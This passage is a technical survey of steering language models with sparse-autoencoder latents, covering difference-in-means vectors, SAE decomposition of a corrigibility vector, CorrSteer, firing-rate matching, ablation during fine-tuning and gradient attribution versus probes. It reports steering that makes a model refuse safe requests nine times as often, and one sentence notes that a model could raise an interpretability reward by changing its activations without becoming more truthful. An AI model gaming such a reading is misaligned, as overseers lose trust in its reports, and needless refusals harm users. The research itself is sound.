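The bridge intervention raised latent 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary to 10 times its maximum at every token. A difference in means suggests which latent to change, whether to raise or lower it, and by how much, but not at which tokens, because averaging discards their positions.

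Suppose a latent fires at 3.0 on 10% of the tokens in group A and 2% of the tokens in group B, and is 0 on the rest. Its average activation is 0.30 in A and 0.06 in B. One way to raise B's average to A's is to add the difference, 0.24, at every token in B. The table compares this edit with others.

| Edit to group B | Value where the latent was silent | Value where it fired | Average | Tokens at 3.0 |
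|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Add 0.24 everywhere | 0.24 | 3.24 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Clamp to 0.30 everywhere | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Clamp to 3.0 everywhere | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| Clamp to 3.0 on 8.2% of the silent tokens | 0 or 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 10% |

Adding 0.24 makes the averages equal, but the latent now has values of 0.24 and 3.24, which occur in neither group. How much this matters depends on how later layers respond to the direction. If they respond in proportion to it, all three edits that give an average of 0.30 have the same average effect. If a later neuron responds only above 2.0, it fires on 10% of tokens in group A and 2% in group B. Adding 0.24 leaves that 2% unchanged, and clamping to 0.30 stops the neuron from firing.

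The average is how often a latent fires times how strongly it fires when it does. Here the groups differ only in frequency, $0.10 \times 3.0$ against $0.02 \times 3.0$, so a faithful edit has to switch the latent on at more tokens. If the latent had instead fired on 10% of tokens in both groups, at 3.0 in A and 0.6 in B, the faithful edit would multiply its existing code in B by five. The two cases have the same averages but need different targets, so a researcher should record the firing rate and the strength separately.

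Even the last row of the table does not specify which silent tokens to choose. If the latent fires at the ends of sentences in group A, switching it on at random positions reproduces the firing rate but in the wrong places. The researcher needs to find out what the extra firings in group A have in common, and a difference in means does not show this.

Moving A towards B by subtracting 0.24 from the latent's activation on every token is no better, because it makes the activation −0.24 on the 90% of tokens where the latent was inactive.

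### Why an SAE misreads a difference-in-means vector

A difference in means over whole activations mixes many properties. Passing it through an SAE's encoder to see which latents it contains, and how strongly, gives a misleading list, and Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They used contrastive activation addition to build a vector for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question, with the corrigible answer appended to one copy and the other answer to the second. They subtracted the activations at the answer token and averaged the differences.

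The encoder's output for the corrigibility vector was almost the same as its output for a vector of zeros. The strongest latent had a code of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zeros, and four of the five strongest latents were the same for both.

The cause is the encoder's offset. Ordinary activations contain a constant component that does not depend on the text, and the encoder learns offsets that cancel it. Suppose a latent's encoder vector gives −90 on a typical activation and its offset is +90. A corrigible prompt gives −84, and so a code of 6, while its opposite gives −90 and a code of 0. The true difference is 6, but subtracting the two activations also removes the constant component, so the encoder computes $6 + 90 = 96$ from the difference vector, and 90 from a vector of zeros. Lengthening the difference vector to match ordinary activations does not help, because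 it does not restore the constant component. Multiplying the vector by ten, for example, gives $60 + 90$.

A difference in means lowers some latents and raises others, but an encoder cannot output a negative code to represent the decreases. Of the latents that fired on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the behaviour. These latents should get negative codes, but the encoder gives them zero.

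Because an SAE cannot give a latent a negative code, it can instead give a positive code to an irrelevant latent that points in roughly the opposite direction. One latent fired strongly on the non-corrigible answers only, so the corrigibility vector pointed away from its direction. A second latent rarely fired on either set of answers, but its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the first. Moving an activation by −1 along the first direction moves it by +0.82 along the second, so the SAE decomposition included the irrelevant second latent as part of corrigibility.

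Mayne and colleagues suggested running the encoder on each activation first and subtracting afterwards. The encoder then sees only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative. Because the decoder is linear, averaging the decomposition over each group gives

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\right) d_i + \left(\bar e^{\,+} - \bar e^{\,-}\right)$$

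The offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancels. The last term is the part of the difference that the dictionary does not reconstruct, so a vector built from latents alone leaves it out. If that vector steers less well than the original, the missing term may be one reason.

Another way round the problem keeps the original vector and corrects it. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement (2025)* subtracts the directions of latents whose descriptions look irrelevant and adds directions whose descriptions match the goal:

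$$v' = \alpha_1 v_{\text{steer}} - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}}$$

This leaves three strengths to choose instead of one, and it depends on the descriptions being right.

### Choosing a vector by its measured effect on text

Steering with a latent's decoder direction does not always make that latent more active in the text the model then writes. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on the names of months when they follow a day, but steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years. They therefore developed SAE-targeted steering, which works backwards from the desired effect.

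1. They added a vector to the activation at layer 12 and had the model write short texts. They ran those texts back through the model, recorded the average code of each of 16,384 latents, and subtracted the averages for unsteered texts. The result is the vector's effect, $y$.
2. They repeated this for 50,000 vectors, using the decoder directions of a wider dictionary.
3. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the effect from the vector, $\hat y = vM + b$. Column $M_j$ of the matrix is the direction that most increases latent $j$ in the text, according to the fit.
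4. To target latent $j$, they took that column and subtracted the direction associated with $b$, the effects that the formula predicts whatever the vector:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

The dose in step 2 is the most transferable part of the method. Chalnev and colleagues scaled each vector until the model's prediction loss on text rose by 0.5. If loss is measured in nats, the usual unit, the probability of the correct next token falls by about 39% on (geometric) average. Every vector therefore raises the loss by the same amount, though some directions need much longer vectors to do so. This scaling affects the fitted matrix, because a direction that disturbs many latents at once reaches the loss limit at a small dose and so shows a small effect on each of them. Chalnev and colleagues think this is why the simple column method works so well. It scored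 0.36 on average, against 0.12 for solving the formula exactly for the desired effect with the pseudoinverse of $M$.

The score is the product of two GPT-4o-mini ratings, each from 0 to 1, one for whether the text is on the target topic and one for coherence. Over nine topics on Gemma 2 2B, the 0.36 compares with 0.22 for a difference in means and 0.13 for the latent's own decoder direction. On the 9B model the scores were closer together, at 0.34, 0.25 and 0.22, and the difference in means did better on four of the nine topics. Each score is the highest from a sweep over strengths, with the best strength picked from the same results, so the scores somewhat overstate how well every method works.

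Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, computed the difference in average codes between desired and undesired texts, as Mayne and colleagues had proposed. In this difference, they set to zero the entries for latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens and for latents that fire most strongly on the marker at the start of a text. They kept a fixed number of the largest remaining increases and decreases, then used Chalnev and colleagues' matrix to find a vector that should produce this pattern.

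The new vectors averaged 0.47 for the 2B model and 0.40 for the 9B model, compared with 0.37 and 0.35 for SAE-targeted steering in the same tests. They were the best of four methods on eight of nine topics in the 2B model and on four of nine in the 9B model.

Soo and colleagues introduced the 1% filter because frequent latents dominated the differences without being specific to the task. But the filter would probably remove the latent in the worked example, which fires on 2% of tokens in one group and 10% in the other. The method also loses the size of the difference, because it rescales the pattern of latents and then the final vector. The population data therefore determine only the proportions between latents, and the researcher still has to choose an overall strength for every token.

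Soo and colleagues looked for the strength at which an intervention becomes harmful. All vectors had length 1, so the strength equals the distance the activation is moved. Prediction of ordinary web text began to worsen sharply at a strength of around 40 for all four methods. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, stayed close to normal below 50 and fell steeply between 50 and 150. These limits apply to one layer of one model, because activations in other layers and models have different lengths.

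One shared limit also hides differences between latents. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped each latent at 20 strengths between 100 and 575, generated 20 replies at each strength, and chose a separate strength for every latent, whereas an earlier benchmark had used a single value for all of them. They chose the strength using some of the replies and scored it on the others, which avoids the inflated score that comes from using the same replies for both.

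### Taking the dose from successful answers

A sweep needs many generated texts for every latent. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, instead read the dose directly from population data. They recorded latent activations while a model answered test questions, correlated each latent with whether the answer was correct, and added the decoder directions of the latents with the highest correlations. The dose for latent $i$ is its average activation $z_{i,j}$ over the correctly answered questions $j$:

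$$c_i = \frac{1}{n_{\text{correct}}}\sum_{j\,\text{correct}} z_{i,j}$$

They added this amount from the last prompt token onwards, so the edit affects the answer but leaves the model's processing of the question mostly unchanged.

The method needs one activation per answer, but each answer contains many tokens. Cho and colleagues usually took the highest activation in the answer. This choice has a large effect on the dose for a latent like the one in the worked example. In a 20-token answer from group A, the latent fires at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, if tokens are independent. The average of the highest values is then about 2.6, while the average over all tokens is 0.30. Cho and colleagues used the average on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with long answers, because doses based on the highest value were too large for stable steering. On a test of harmful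 requests, using the average instead of the highest value cut the refusal score from 67.5% to zero.

Steering Gemma 2 2B with one latent from each layer raised accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 55.5% and refusals of harmful requests from 46.6% to 73.8%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the fixed steering strength, since different steps of a calculation need different steering.

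They also varied the dose for refusals, multiplying all the coefficients by the same factor.

| Multiple of the average | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Cho and colleagues consider the unmodified average the best setting, and the table shows that going above it doesn't increase refusals of harmful requests. But at the average, the model refuses safe requests nine times as often as before, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that over-refusal remains low. Half the average achieves more than half of the gain and adds about a third as many wrongful refusals. The average activation is a sensible place to start a sweep, but it doesn't determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

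The direction of the edit also matters. Subtracting the latents that correlated most with wrong answers, one in each layer, cut accuracy on a test of social bias from 75.4% to 12.2%. A latent that fires on wrong answers is often already zero on right ones, so subtracting a constant pushes it below zero on questions the model was answering correctly, as in the worked example.

A control with shuffled labels scored 6.2% on MMLU, and one with randomly chosen latents scored 6.3%. Both scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, although Cho and colleagues describe them as near chance. The steered model had probably stopped giving valid answers. The controls show that the choice of latents matters and that a dose taken from natural activations can break a model when applied to the wrong latent.

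*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL) (2026)* uses the same selection by correlation but scales each latent by the standard deviation of its activation and multiplies everything by one global strength. In group A of the worked example, the standard deviation is 0.90, three times the average, so the two rules would give a rare latent interventions of quite different sizes unless the global strength compensated.

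### Matching firing rates instead of averages

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, drops average activations and describes a dataset by how often each latent fires. For latent $i$, with firing rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ in two datasets and $m$ halfway between them, the distance between the datasets is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$j_i = H(m) - \tfrac12 H(p_A) - \tfrac12 H(p_B)$$

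where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. It measures how much one observation of the latent, firing or silent, reveals about which dataset a token came from. For rates of 10% and 2% it is 0.022 bits, out of a possible 1. The divergence ignores strength, which does no harm in that example but would miss a latent that fires equally often in both datasets and more strongly in one.

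The design then estimates how a small push along a vector $v$ would change the firing rates. For a latent with encoder vector $w_i$, the predicted change in its rate is proportional to

$$p_i\,(1-p_i)\;w_i \cdot v$$

The same push therefore changes the firing rate of a latent that fires on 2% of tokens about a thirteenth as much as that of one that fires on half of them. The edit is still a constant vector, but it is meant to change which tokens cross the latent's firing threshold. A push of 0.24 would switch the latent on at tokens that were just short of the threshold, which is closer to what group A does than a faint activation on every token would be.

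Substituting these predictions gives the total divergence from the target dataset as a quadratic function of the weights on the decoder directions. The algorithm repeatedly adds the latent that lowers this divergence most, then recomputes the weights of all the latents chosen so far, because their directions overlap. It skips any latent that would move the model farther from general text than the researcher allows.

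Morise tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B write one question about a topic, using only steering to control which of seven kinds of question they wrote, such as questions about causes or implementation. A judge model classified the questions. Steering at layer 31 of Gemma produced the intended kind at least 80% of the time for all seven, and it beat a written instruction on five. For questions about scope, steering succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the instruction. The instruction did better on questions about criteria, succeeding 97.5% of the time compared with 80% for steering.

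Each steering result is the best of up to 34 combinations of strength and limit, chosen on the same 200 topics used to compute the score. The judge model had also filtered the example questions used to build the vectors, so the way it applied each category affected both the target and the grading. One constant in the approximation is unknown, so the calculation gives the proportions between latents but not the overall strength, which Morise swept by hand.

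In a separate safety experiment, Morise examined the ten latents that a simpler version of the method ranked highest for resisting jailbreaks. Four fired on dangerous content or on phrases that mark compliance or refusal, and the other six on phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". Many of the chosen latents fired at similar rates on harmful and harmless replies, so ranking latents by the difference in firing rate would have missed them.

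Morise also tested how long an edit lasts. Adding the vector at one token changed the firing rates in later layers at that token, and the dose that brought them closest to the target was similar in each layer. Hardly any of the change carried over to the next token, so for this kind of target the edit has to be repeated at every token the model generates.

### Targets during training

A researcher can also apply an edit during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, usually to prevent training from strengthening an unwanted property. For example, training on bad advice strengthened GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. If the researcher ablates that latent's direction during fine-tuning, strengthening the latent no longer lowers the training loss.

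With several unwanted latents, the ablation is the subspace edit used for the days of the week, with the coordinates set to zero on every training token. If the columns of $V$ span the latents' decoder directions, the new activation is

$$x' = x - VV^\top x$$

The later layers receive nothing along these directions. Training also cannot improve the loss by changing what the earlier layers write there, because the gradient that reaches them is

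$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = (I - VV^\top)\,\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}$$

and its component along $V$ is zero. The target is complete removal, at every token, of a set of directions instead of one. Once fine-tuning ends, the model runs without the edit, and the hope is that it has learned the task by some other means.

The protection depends on how closely the ablated directions match the ones the model uses. If the model uses a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the ablated one, the ablation leaves 71% of that direction's length, and training can still use it. The model may also represent the same property in another layer. If the ablated directions carry something the task needs, the model will learn the task less well or by a less direct method.

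The same reasoning supports the opposite edit, which adds the persona direction throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The edit supplies the push that training would otherwise teach the model, so training should change the weights less to produce it. Removing the edit afterwards should then leave a better-behaved model. The result is sensitive to the size of the edit. If it is too small, the model still learns some of the push, and if it is too large, the model learns to counteract it.

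A feature can also be part of the training objective. Goodfire published *Features as Rewards*, on using interpretability to reduce hallucinations, in February 2026, and *Predictive Data Debugging*, on revealing and shaping what a model will learn before training begins, in June. The population statistics have to support a different claim for a reward than for a clamp. A clamp requires a direction that affects the model's current output, while a reward requires a reading that stays accurate as training optimizes the model to raise it. A model can raise a reward for truthfulness by becoming more truthful, or by changing its activations so that the reading improves but its answers do not.

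## Why an association does not fix the effect of an intervention

Clamping a latent changes what a model writes only if later layers respond to the latent's direction. Population statistics do not measure that response. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues worked out how much an association can differ from the effect of an intervention, and why.

### Attribution

Let $H$ be the activations at one layer, at every token position of a prompt after the first. Let $F(H)$ be the output the researcher wants to change, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to $H$, and its average effect over prompts is $\mathbb{E}[F(H+\Delta(H)) - F(H)]$.

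The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ has one entry for each number in $H$, which gives the rate at which the output rises as that number rises. Multiplying the edit by the gradient entry by entry and adding up the products gives an estimate of the change in output. The average of this estimate over prompts is the attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

If the gradient is $(0.5, -0.2)$ and the edit adds 2 to the first activation and 1 to the second, the estimated change in the output is $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$. This estimate is exact when the output changes linearly along the edit and approximate otherwise.

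An attribution is specific to an intervention, so one latent can have different attributions for different interventions. For example, a latent that never fires on a set of prompts has an attribution of zero for ablation on those prompts, but it can have a large one for steering.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures such effects directly. The researcher replaces part of the activation with zero, an average, or its value from another prompt, then reruns the rest of the model. Each latent needs a separate run on each prompt, which would take about 29 million runs for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and the 1,755 prompts that Guo and colleagues set aside for evaluation.

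Attribution patching estimates all of these effects with one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that computes gradients during training. Each pass gives the gradient for every activation, and the estimate for any latent is then a dot product. The total is 1,755 backward passes, however many latents the dictionary has. Neel Nanda described the method in 2023, and the search for the neurons behind verb agreement in Llama used the same kind of product. Guo and colleagues report that their calculations took at most about two GPU-hours per model and analysis.

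### The change a probe implies

A rank or a correlation doesn't predict how much the output will change, so it can't be compared with an attribution directly. A linear probe can. Guo and colleagues take a latent's score on each prompt, which is the dot product of its decoder direction with the activation at the final token, and fit a straight line that predicts the output from the score. If the slope is $\beta$, the probe-implied change is

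$$\rho(\Delta) = \beta \times (\text{average change in the score caused by the edit})$$

For example, if the log-probability is 0.3 higher on prompts whose score is 1 higher, the probe implies that adding 1 to the score will raise the log-probability by 0.3.

### Identical data, different responses

Guo and colleagues prove that statistics computed from natural prompts do not, in general, determine an attribution. The argument has five steps.

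1. A correlation, rank test, difference in means or probe coefficient depends only on the observed pairs of activations and outputs. Two models with the same pairs get the same value.
2. Those pairs show how the output responds only along directions in which the observed activations differ from one another. Let $V$ be the space of these directions. With $n$ prompts, it has at most $n-1$ dimensions.
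3. An edit can have a part that lies outside $V$.
4. Take any response $F$, and any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$. Let $x_1$ be one of the observed activations. The function $F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_1)$ equals $F$ at every observed activation, because the added term is zero there.
5. After an edit, the two responses differ on average by the dot product of $\zeta$ and the average edit. Since $\zeta$ can have any length and either sign, the attribution could be any number.

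Suppose, for example, that a layer has two units, and that three prompts give the activations $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ and the outputs 0, 1 and 2. A researcher wants to add the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ at strength 1.

| Model's response | Outputs on the three prompts | Probe coefficient for $d$ | Effect of adding $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0, 1, 2 | 1.67 | 0.6 |
| $x_1 + 5x_2$ | 0, 1, 2 | 1.67 | 4.6 |
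| $x_1 - 5x_2$ | 0, 1, 2 | 1.67 | −3.4 |

The second unit never varies in the data, so nothing in the data distinguishes the three models. The probe implies the same incorrect change for all three.

The proof assumes that if one response is possible, the same response plus a linear function is also possible. The conclusion would not follow if there were a reason to rule out the second and third models. Assuming that the model responds smoothly does not rule them out, because adding a linear function to a smooth response leaves it smooth.

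More varied prompts help, because if the activations vary in every direction, $V$ is the whole space and the proof no longer applies. But Guo and colleagues compared prompts within matched groups of at most eleven, which is far too few for this. In the median case, over 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside the space that its group covered. This is mostly because the groups were small and the layers were large. A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have about 99.3% of its length outside any ten-dimensional space.

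The effect is still knowable to anyone who has the model's weights, because the gradient supplies exactly what the observed pairs leave out.

### Three sources of the gap

Even with unlimited prompts, the probe-implied change can differ from the attribution. Guo and colleagues split the difference exactly into three terms. Write $\gamma$ for the average gradient and $\bar u$ for the average edit. Write $v$ for the change in the whole activation that usually accompanies the change the edit makes in the latent's score, which is Haufe's activation pattern again. Finally, let $\beta_\star$ be the slope of a least-squares regression of the output on all of $H$. Then

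$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{v^\top(\beta_\star - \gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)^\top \gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta - \bar u)^\top(\nabla F - \gamma)\right]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}$$

They give a small example of each term. The actual-effect column in the table comes from applying each edit to the stated response.

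| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Actual effect | Term responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to the first unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | omitted variable |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | edit-gradient covariance |

The Stein residual arises because a regression slope measures differences between prompts, while a gradient measures the response at each prompt. In the first row, the straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both of them. The residual is zero if the response is linear or if the activations follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction, but latents that are zero on most tokens are far from normal.

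The second row matters most for choosing latents. Two units always have the same value, $H = (X, X)$, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first unit predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising this unit by 1 raises the output by 1. In natural prompts, the second unit rises by 1 whenever the first does, so $v = (1,1)$. The edit raises only the first, so $\bar u = (1,0)$. The gradient is $(0,1)$, so the true effect is $(0,1)\cdot(1,0) = 0$ and the omitted-variable term is $(0,1)\cdot(v - \bar u) = (0,1)\cdot(0,1) = 1$.

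In a language model, the second unit could be another latent that has absorbed part of the same property, or the same information at another token position. If a latent fires only in the middle of the prompt, a probe on the final token will predict that ablating the latent has no effect, even if it does.

The covariance term is zero for steering because the edit is the same on every prompt. For an ablation, both the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it (the gradient) can vary across prompts. In the third row, the gradient is 0 where the latent is inactive and 1 where it is active. The average edit times the average gradient is $-1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$, but the attribution is −1 because the edit is nonzero only on prompts where the gradient is 1.

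An ablation's attribution is especially likely to be wrong for rare latents when it is computed only from the average activation and average gradient. This calculation omits the covariance between the two. At one position, the ratio of the covariance part to the average part is the correlation between activation and gradient, multiplied by each one's standard deviation divided by its mean. A latent that fires at 3.0 on 10% of tokens has a standard deviation three times its mean. If the gradient's standard deviation equals the size of its mean and the correlation is 0.4, the covariance part is 1.2 times as large as the average part, so it reverses the sign of the attribution when the two parts have opposite signs.

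The third row also shows that the attribution isn't always the better prediction. Setting the activation to zero lowers the average output by 0.5, as the probe implies, because natural prompts already produce activations of zero. The gradient overestimates the drop because it extends the slope at 2 down to zero. Guo and colleagues compare probes with first-order effects, so experiments are needed to check whether those effects are close to the real ones.

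### Four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one published dictionary for one residual-stream layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving the last letter of a word, working out who received an object in a short story, and subtracting two-digit numbers. They chose candidate latents from natural prompts using FDFI, a feature-importance method that accounts for correlations between latents.

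The table shows the size of the attribution as a share of the probe coefficient when the researchers steer by one unit, and how well each method predicted the effect of setting one latent to zero. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

| Model | Attribution ÷ probe coefficient (median) | Error of gradient | Error of probe | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
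|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 0.026 | 0.329 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 0.097 | 0.216 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 0.082 | 0.196 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 0.009 | 0.308 | 97% | 35% |

The probe gets the sign right only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, mainly because it predicts zero whenever the latent is silent at the final token, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. To see how much this mattered, the researchers fitted other probes to scores averaged over all positions. Those probes almost never implied zero, but they still predicted much larger changes than the gradient did. The attribution was between 6% and 30% of what they implied, and the signs disagreed for 16% to 54% of latents. The probe's design therefore partly explains the low sign agreement, but not the exaggerated sizes.

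The researchers also tested whether noise could explain the gap, since a coefficient estimated from few prompts can be large by chance. They simulated the case where each true coefficient equals the attribution and only sampling noise separates the two. The median ratio would then have been between 7% and 23%, and in all 20,000 simulations it was higher than the observed ratio. The evidence for a single latent is often weaker, with a significant gap in 227 of 756 pairs of a latent and a task. The gap also appeared with a second dictionary for each of the three larger models.

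They tested steering on the ten latents with the largest probe coefficients for each task. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect per unit, whereas the gradient-based attribution matched the effect's sign in all 380 cases and its size almost exactly. Steering was an easy test for the attribution, because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a gradient is by definition the response to a very small step. In the ablations, which are a harder test, the gradient's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only at about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. For Gemma, the gradient usually gets the direction right but predicts the size less accurately.

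In the "Turkish" example, removing FDFI's top-ranked latent did almost nothing, while removing the 23rd raised the answer's probability. The gradient came close to predicting both results. On the prompts used for selection, the attribution for ablating the 23rd latent was 0.088, twenty times that for the first. The top-ranked latent contributes a lot to the activation, but in a direction that barely affects this answer. The probe coefficient was also larger in magnitude for the 23rd latent (0.091 against 0.004), so the example counts against FDFI's ranking more than against probes.

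### Choosing latents by attribution

Attribution also changes which latents a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues used several methods to choose sets of up to ten latents per task, ablated each set on held-out prompts, and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by difference in means in 24 combinations and by FDFI in 23. The advantage over FDFI was not statistically reliable after accounting for uncertainty across tasks, and on Gemma 2 2B the FDFI sets had a larger effect on average.

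The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their main results. It also somewhat favours attribution, because attribution picks the set with the largest predicted effect and the test measures effect size. Guo and colleagues say that the value of a larger effect depends on the goal. A researcher who wants to remove one behaviour without disturbing others may prefer a smaller change.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares selection methods across several tasks and ways of steering, and likewise reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is consistently suboptimal. It also finds that latents whose directions closely resemble a probe's direction steer about equally well, and therefore proposes adding the narrower latents that feature splitting produces. This fits the omitted-variable term, since an edit that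 also moves the latents that normally accompany the chosen one is closer to the change the probe learned from.

### Large doses and small samples

The gradient describes the response at the starting point, so it becomes less reliable as the intervention grows. Guo and colleagues measured this by adding multiples of each latent's maximum activation at the final token. At one maximum, the attribution was wrong by more than half its size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected latents, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this rose to 65% to 74%. Templeton's team set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, well beyond the range where a gradient would have predicted the effect reliably.

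The table shows in how many of the 28 combinations of model and task each ranking put the latent with the largest measured steering response per unit first. Picking a candidate at random would succeed in about three.

| Step size | Attribution | FDFI | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation of the score | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 × maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
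| 5 × maximum activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At the strongest dose, no ranking did much better than chance, but for at least 95% of latents the attribution was still closer to the measured response than the probe coefficient was.

A gradient can miss a large effect. Suppose an attention weight is the logistic function of a sum. The sum is 4.6, so the weight is 0.99, and the curve is almost flat there. If ablating a latent lowers the sum by 6, the gradient predicts that the weight falls by 0.06. It actually falls by 0.79, to 0.20. Adding a term for the curvature raises the estimated fall to 0.23, which is still far too small. Proposed refinements for this kind of saturation include averaging gradients along the path of the edit and the second-order correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026). For a strong clamp, it is safer to use attribution to draw up a shortlist and then run the clamp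 itself.

The experiments also rest on few prompts per group. Most analyses needed at least three prompts per group, which left 180 to 195 groups per model. The task about who received an object supplied 71 of these groups, while the task behind the "Turkish" example supplied two or three. In a simulation with sparse activations, the 95% confidence intervals for the Stein residual contained the true value only about 82% of the time, so they are too narrow. Llama contributed just 23 latent-task pairs to the main comparison. The output was always the log-probability of a given answer, so the results don't show whether text the model generates freely would stay coherent.

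### Latents that follow the input and latents that move the output

Some latents may be poor targets for steering because they mainly respond to what the model has just read. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) test this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* with two scores. Both start from the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores directly to a latent's decoder direction. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are those the direction would promote most if later layers had no effect.

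The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly that are also among these 20. The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the strongest latent activation on that prompt. They then take the listed token that the model now ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|\mathcal V|$ tokens, and compute

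$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|\mathcal V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

A latent scores near 1 if steering makes one of its own listed words almost certain to come next, and near 0 if steering has no such effect. On a neutral prompt, the unsteered term is close to zero, so one model run per latent is enough.

Choosing a latent by the texts that activate it can favor one that steers poorly, as two latents in Gemma 2 2B show. One in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it has no visible effect at low strength, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at moderate strength produces a fluent sentence about a girl's messy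 hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. The few latents with both tended to promote words that often follow the latent's main word. For example, one whose top word was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

They then steered with each latent on 50 prompts and counted how many of its 20 listed words appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 words over all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping latents at random made no difference to the average. Some of the improvement is expected, because the selection score and the success measure use the same 20 words. Later layers alone averaged about 0.8, so using later layers doesn't explain all of the improvement.

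AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores topic, fluency and instruction following, is a more independent check. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement in their abstract, but this is relative to the benchmark's originally published results for latents, which were lower than their own unfiltered results. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter.

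A latent with a low output score may still affect the output. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and they may influence the output through later layers without directly promoting any particular word. The output score finds latents that are good at making a model produce certain words, whereas the attribution measures the effect of a small change in the latent on whatever output the researcher has chosen. For a latent related to refusal or deception, the attribution is usually closer to what a researcher wants to know.

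### A matched direction that never fires

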